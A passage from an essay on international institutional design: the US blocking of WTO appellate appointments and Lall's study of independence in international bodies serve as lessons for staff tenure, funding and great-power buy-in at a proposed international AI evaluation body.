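Brazil asked for a dispute panel on new American tariffs on 24 November 2026, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The objection only delayed the case, because the United States cannot block a second request on its own.

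Appointments to the appeal court, by contrast, need a consensus in favour. The judges serve four-year terms that members can renew once. In 2016 the United States refused to support a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge, and cited rulings he had taken part in. It has blocked all new appointments since 2017, according to RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. An appeal needs three judges, and only one was left after two judges' terms ended in December 2019.

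The United States could block rulings without breaking the rule on adopting them, because a panel's report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and the appeals court has no judges to decide one. Any losing government can therefore suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing, which trade lawyers call an "appeal into the void". Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reported that the United States did this in February, after losing a case about its clean-energy tax credits.

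At the November meeting, Colombia proposed for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, that the WTO begin filling the vacancies. The United States refused again. It says the court created obligations that governments had never accepted, and lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. In its April statement, USTR said the limits on the court protect American sovereignty by keeping the country from becoming subject to rules Congress has not approved. The law professor Henry Gao considers the American criticisms deeply flawed.

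Even if Gao is right, the complaint shows a drawback of reverse voting. A government that thought a ruling was wrong had almost no chance of stopping it. Members could correct the court's reading of the rules by a three-quarters vote, but they have not used that power. With no practical way to overturn rulings, the United States blocked appointments to the court instead.

The WTO's dispute system has not stopped entirely. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that a WTO legal director counted 25 appeals to an appeals body that cannot hear them, four of them in the past year, and said many countries choose not to appeal. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that members had still brought 55 new cases by October. If the count starts in December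 2019, that is about eight a year, compared with more than 20 a year before. In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and others set up a substitute appeal procedure for disputes among themselves, which the United States has not joined.

This suggests that an AI body would protect its staff better with single long terms than with renewable ones, because no government could threaten to withhold renewal. The body would also need a default for when members cannot agree on a successor. The incumbent could stay on, or the body could draw a name from a list of qualified candidates. A draw seems better, because if the incumbent stayed on, members who liked that judge or director could block every replacement.

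Secure terms would also have protected Bustani and the *Doing Business* staff on short contracts, but they can protect a bad manager too. The head should therefore be removable only for stated reasons, after a hearing before an independent tribunal, and should keep their pay and authority until the tribunal rules.

### Independence on paper and in practice

The most direct statistical evidence on whether formal independence works comes from *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), by the political scientist Ranjit Lall. He compared 53 international bodies, mostly in development, health, education, humanitarian aid and the environment. He measured their performance with ratings that the governments of Britain, Australia, Sweden, the Netherlands and Denmark published between 2008 and 2013. The ratings covered whether a body achieved its aims, used money well and responded to the people it affected.

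Lall then scored each body's independence on six points:

- whether the staff propose policies
- whether the staff draft the budget
- whether the staff prepare the governing board's agenda
- whether the board decides by majority instead of unanimity
- how much of its contributions come from sources other than governments
- how much of its income it earns itself

He scored each body twice, once from its written rules and once from its practice, using financial records and a survey of the bodies' heads. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.35 and not statistically significant.

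Independence in practice predicted better performance in five of six analyses, each at the 1 per cent significance level. In the analysis that averaged all the ratings, each extra point of independence was associated with a rating 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Independence on paper was not a significant predictor in any of the six. The results held when Lall allowed for how unequal the members' power was, how similarly they voted at the UN and how widely they were spread geographically.

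Lall attributes this to a change in governments' incentives. When governments set up a body, they want it to serve a common purpose, but if one of its decisions later threatens a national interest, they interfere despite the rules. He argues that governments damage performance more often than staff do, although *Doing Business* is a clear case of staff doing the damage.

He illustrates this with two UN food agencies of similar size and membership. At the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), committees of governments write the proposals and members nearly always decide by consensus, although the formal rules have the head of the agency propose its programme and the members decide most questions by majority vote. The World Food Programme (WFP) has similar rules, but its staff do prepare the plans and budget. During the Cold War, it carried out projects in Cuba, Vietnam and other Soviet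 allies despite informal American opposition.

Compulsory dues protect a body only if members pay them. The FAO's members owe fixed dues, but from 1980 rich governments reduced, delayed or withheld their contributions. The WFP performed better even though it depends on voluntary contributions. An AI evaluator funded by dues would also need reserves and a penalty for non-payment, such as loss of voting rights. Its members would probably agree to a smaller budget if they could not choose what their money paid for. A partial solution is to fund the core tests from dues and accept voluntary money only for a common pool.

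Lall's study measured performance, not impartiality. The five governments that supplied the ratings were all rich Western donors, although surveys that included developing countries mostly agreed with them. A sample of 53 could miss a modest effect, so his results don't show that rules are useless. Good performance may also lead governments to allow more independence. Lall tried to rule this out statistically but says those results need caution.

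Lall found that international bodies had more practical independence when their work was highly technical and they had strong outside partners. AI evaluation is technical, but his reasoning assumes that the staff know more than the governments, and an international AI secretariat might know less than the American or British institute. Its richest partners would often be the companies whose models it tested, so relying on them for protection from governments could lead to capture by industry.

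### Would the great powers join?

These safeguards make a body less useful to any government that expects to control it. The United States could refuse to join, and an allocator would then have no authority over most of the world's compute.

The record only partly supports this fear. The United States accepted reverse voting at both the WTO and the OPCW in the 1990s. It wanted trade rulings that other countries could not block, and it has filed 124 WTO complaints, more than any other member, according to Mail & Guardian. A great power may accept a body it cannot steer if that body also restrains its rivals.

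However, the United States then limited what it had accepted. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate required that no samples leave the country for analysis. Those conditions weaken both reverse voting and replication abroad. The United States also disabled the WTO's appeal court while remaining a member. Great powers may therefore join a well-protected body but keep a way to avoid its decisions, which fits Lall's account of changing incentives.

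Offering the leading power control from the start, as MacAskill's design does, makes it more likely to join but gives up much of the protection against political criteria. The alternative is safeguards that still work when a great power stops cooperating. The WTO's substitute appeal procedure still works for the countries that joined it. Similarly, an AI evaluator's remaining members could keep testing downloadable models and publishing the results. An allocator has no such fallback, because it cannot allocate chips that an exporting government refuses to license.

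Some safeguards do not need a treaty. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older methods of control, from referees to published accounts, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. They chose the examples themselves, and methods that failed early are less likely to be on such a list. Still, a national institute could publish its reasons for choosing each test and invite a rival country's institute to regrade the answers, without asking any other government to give up a veto.
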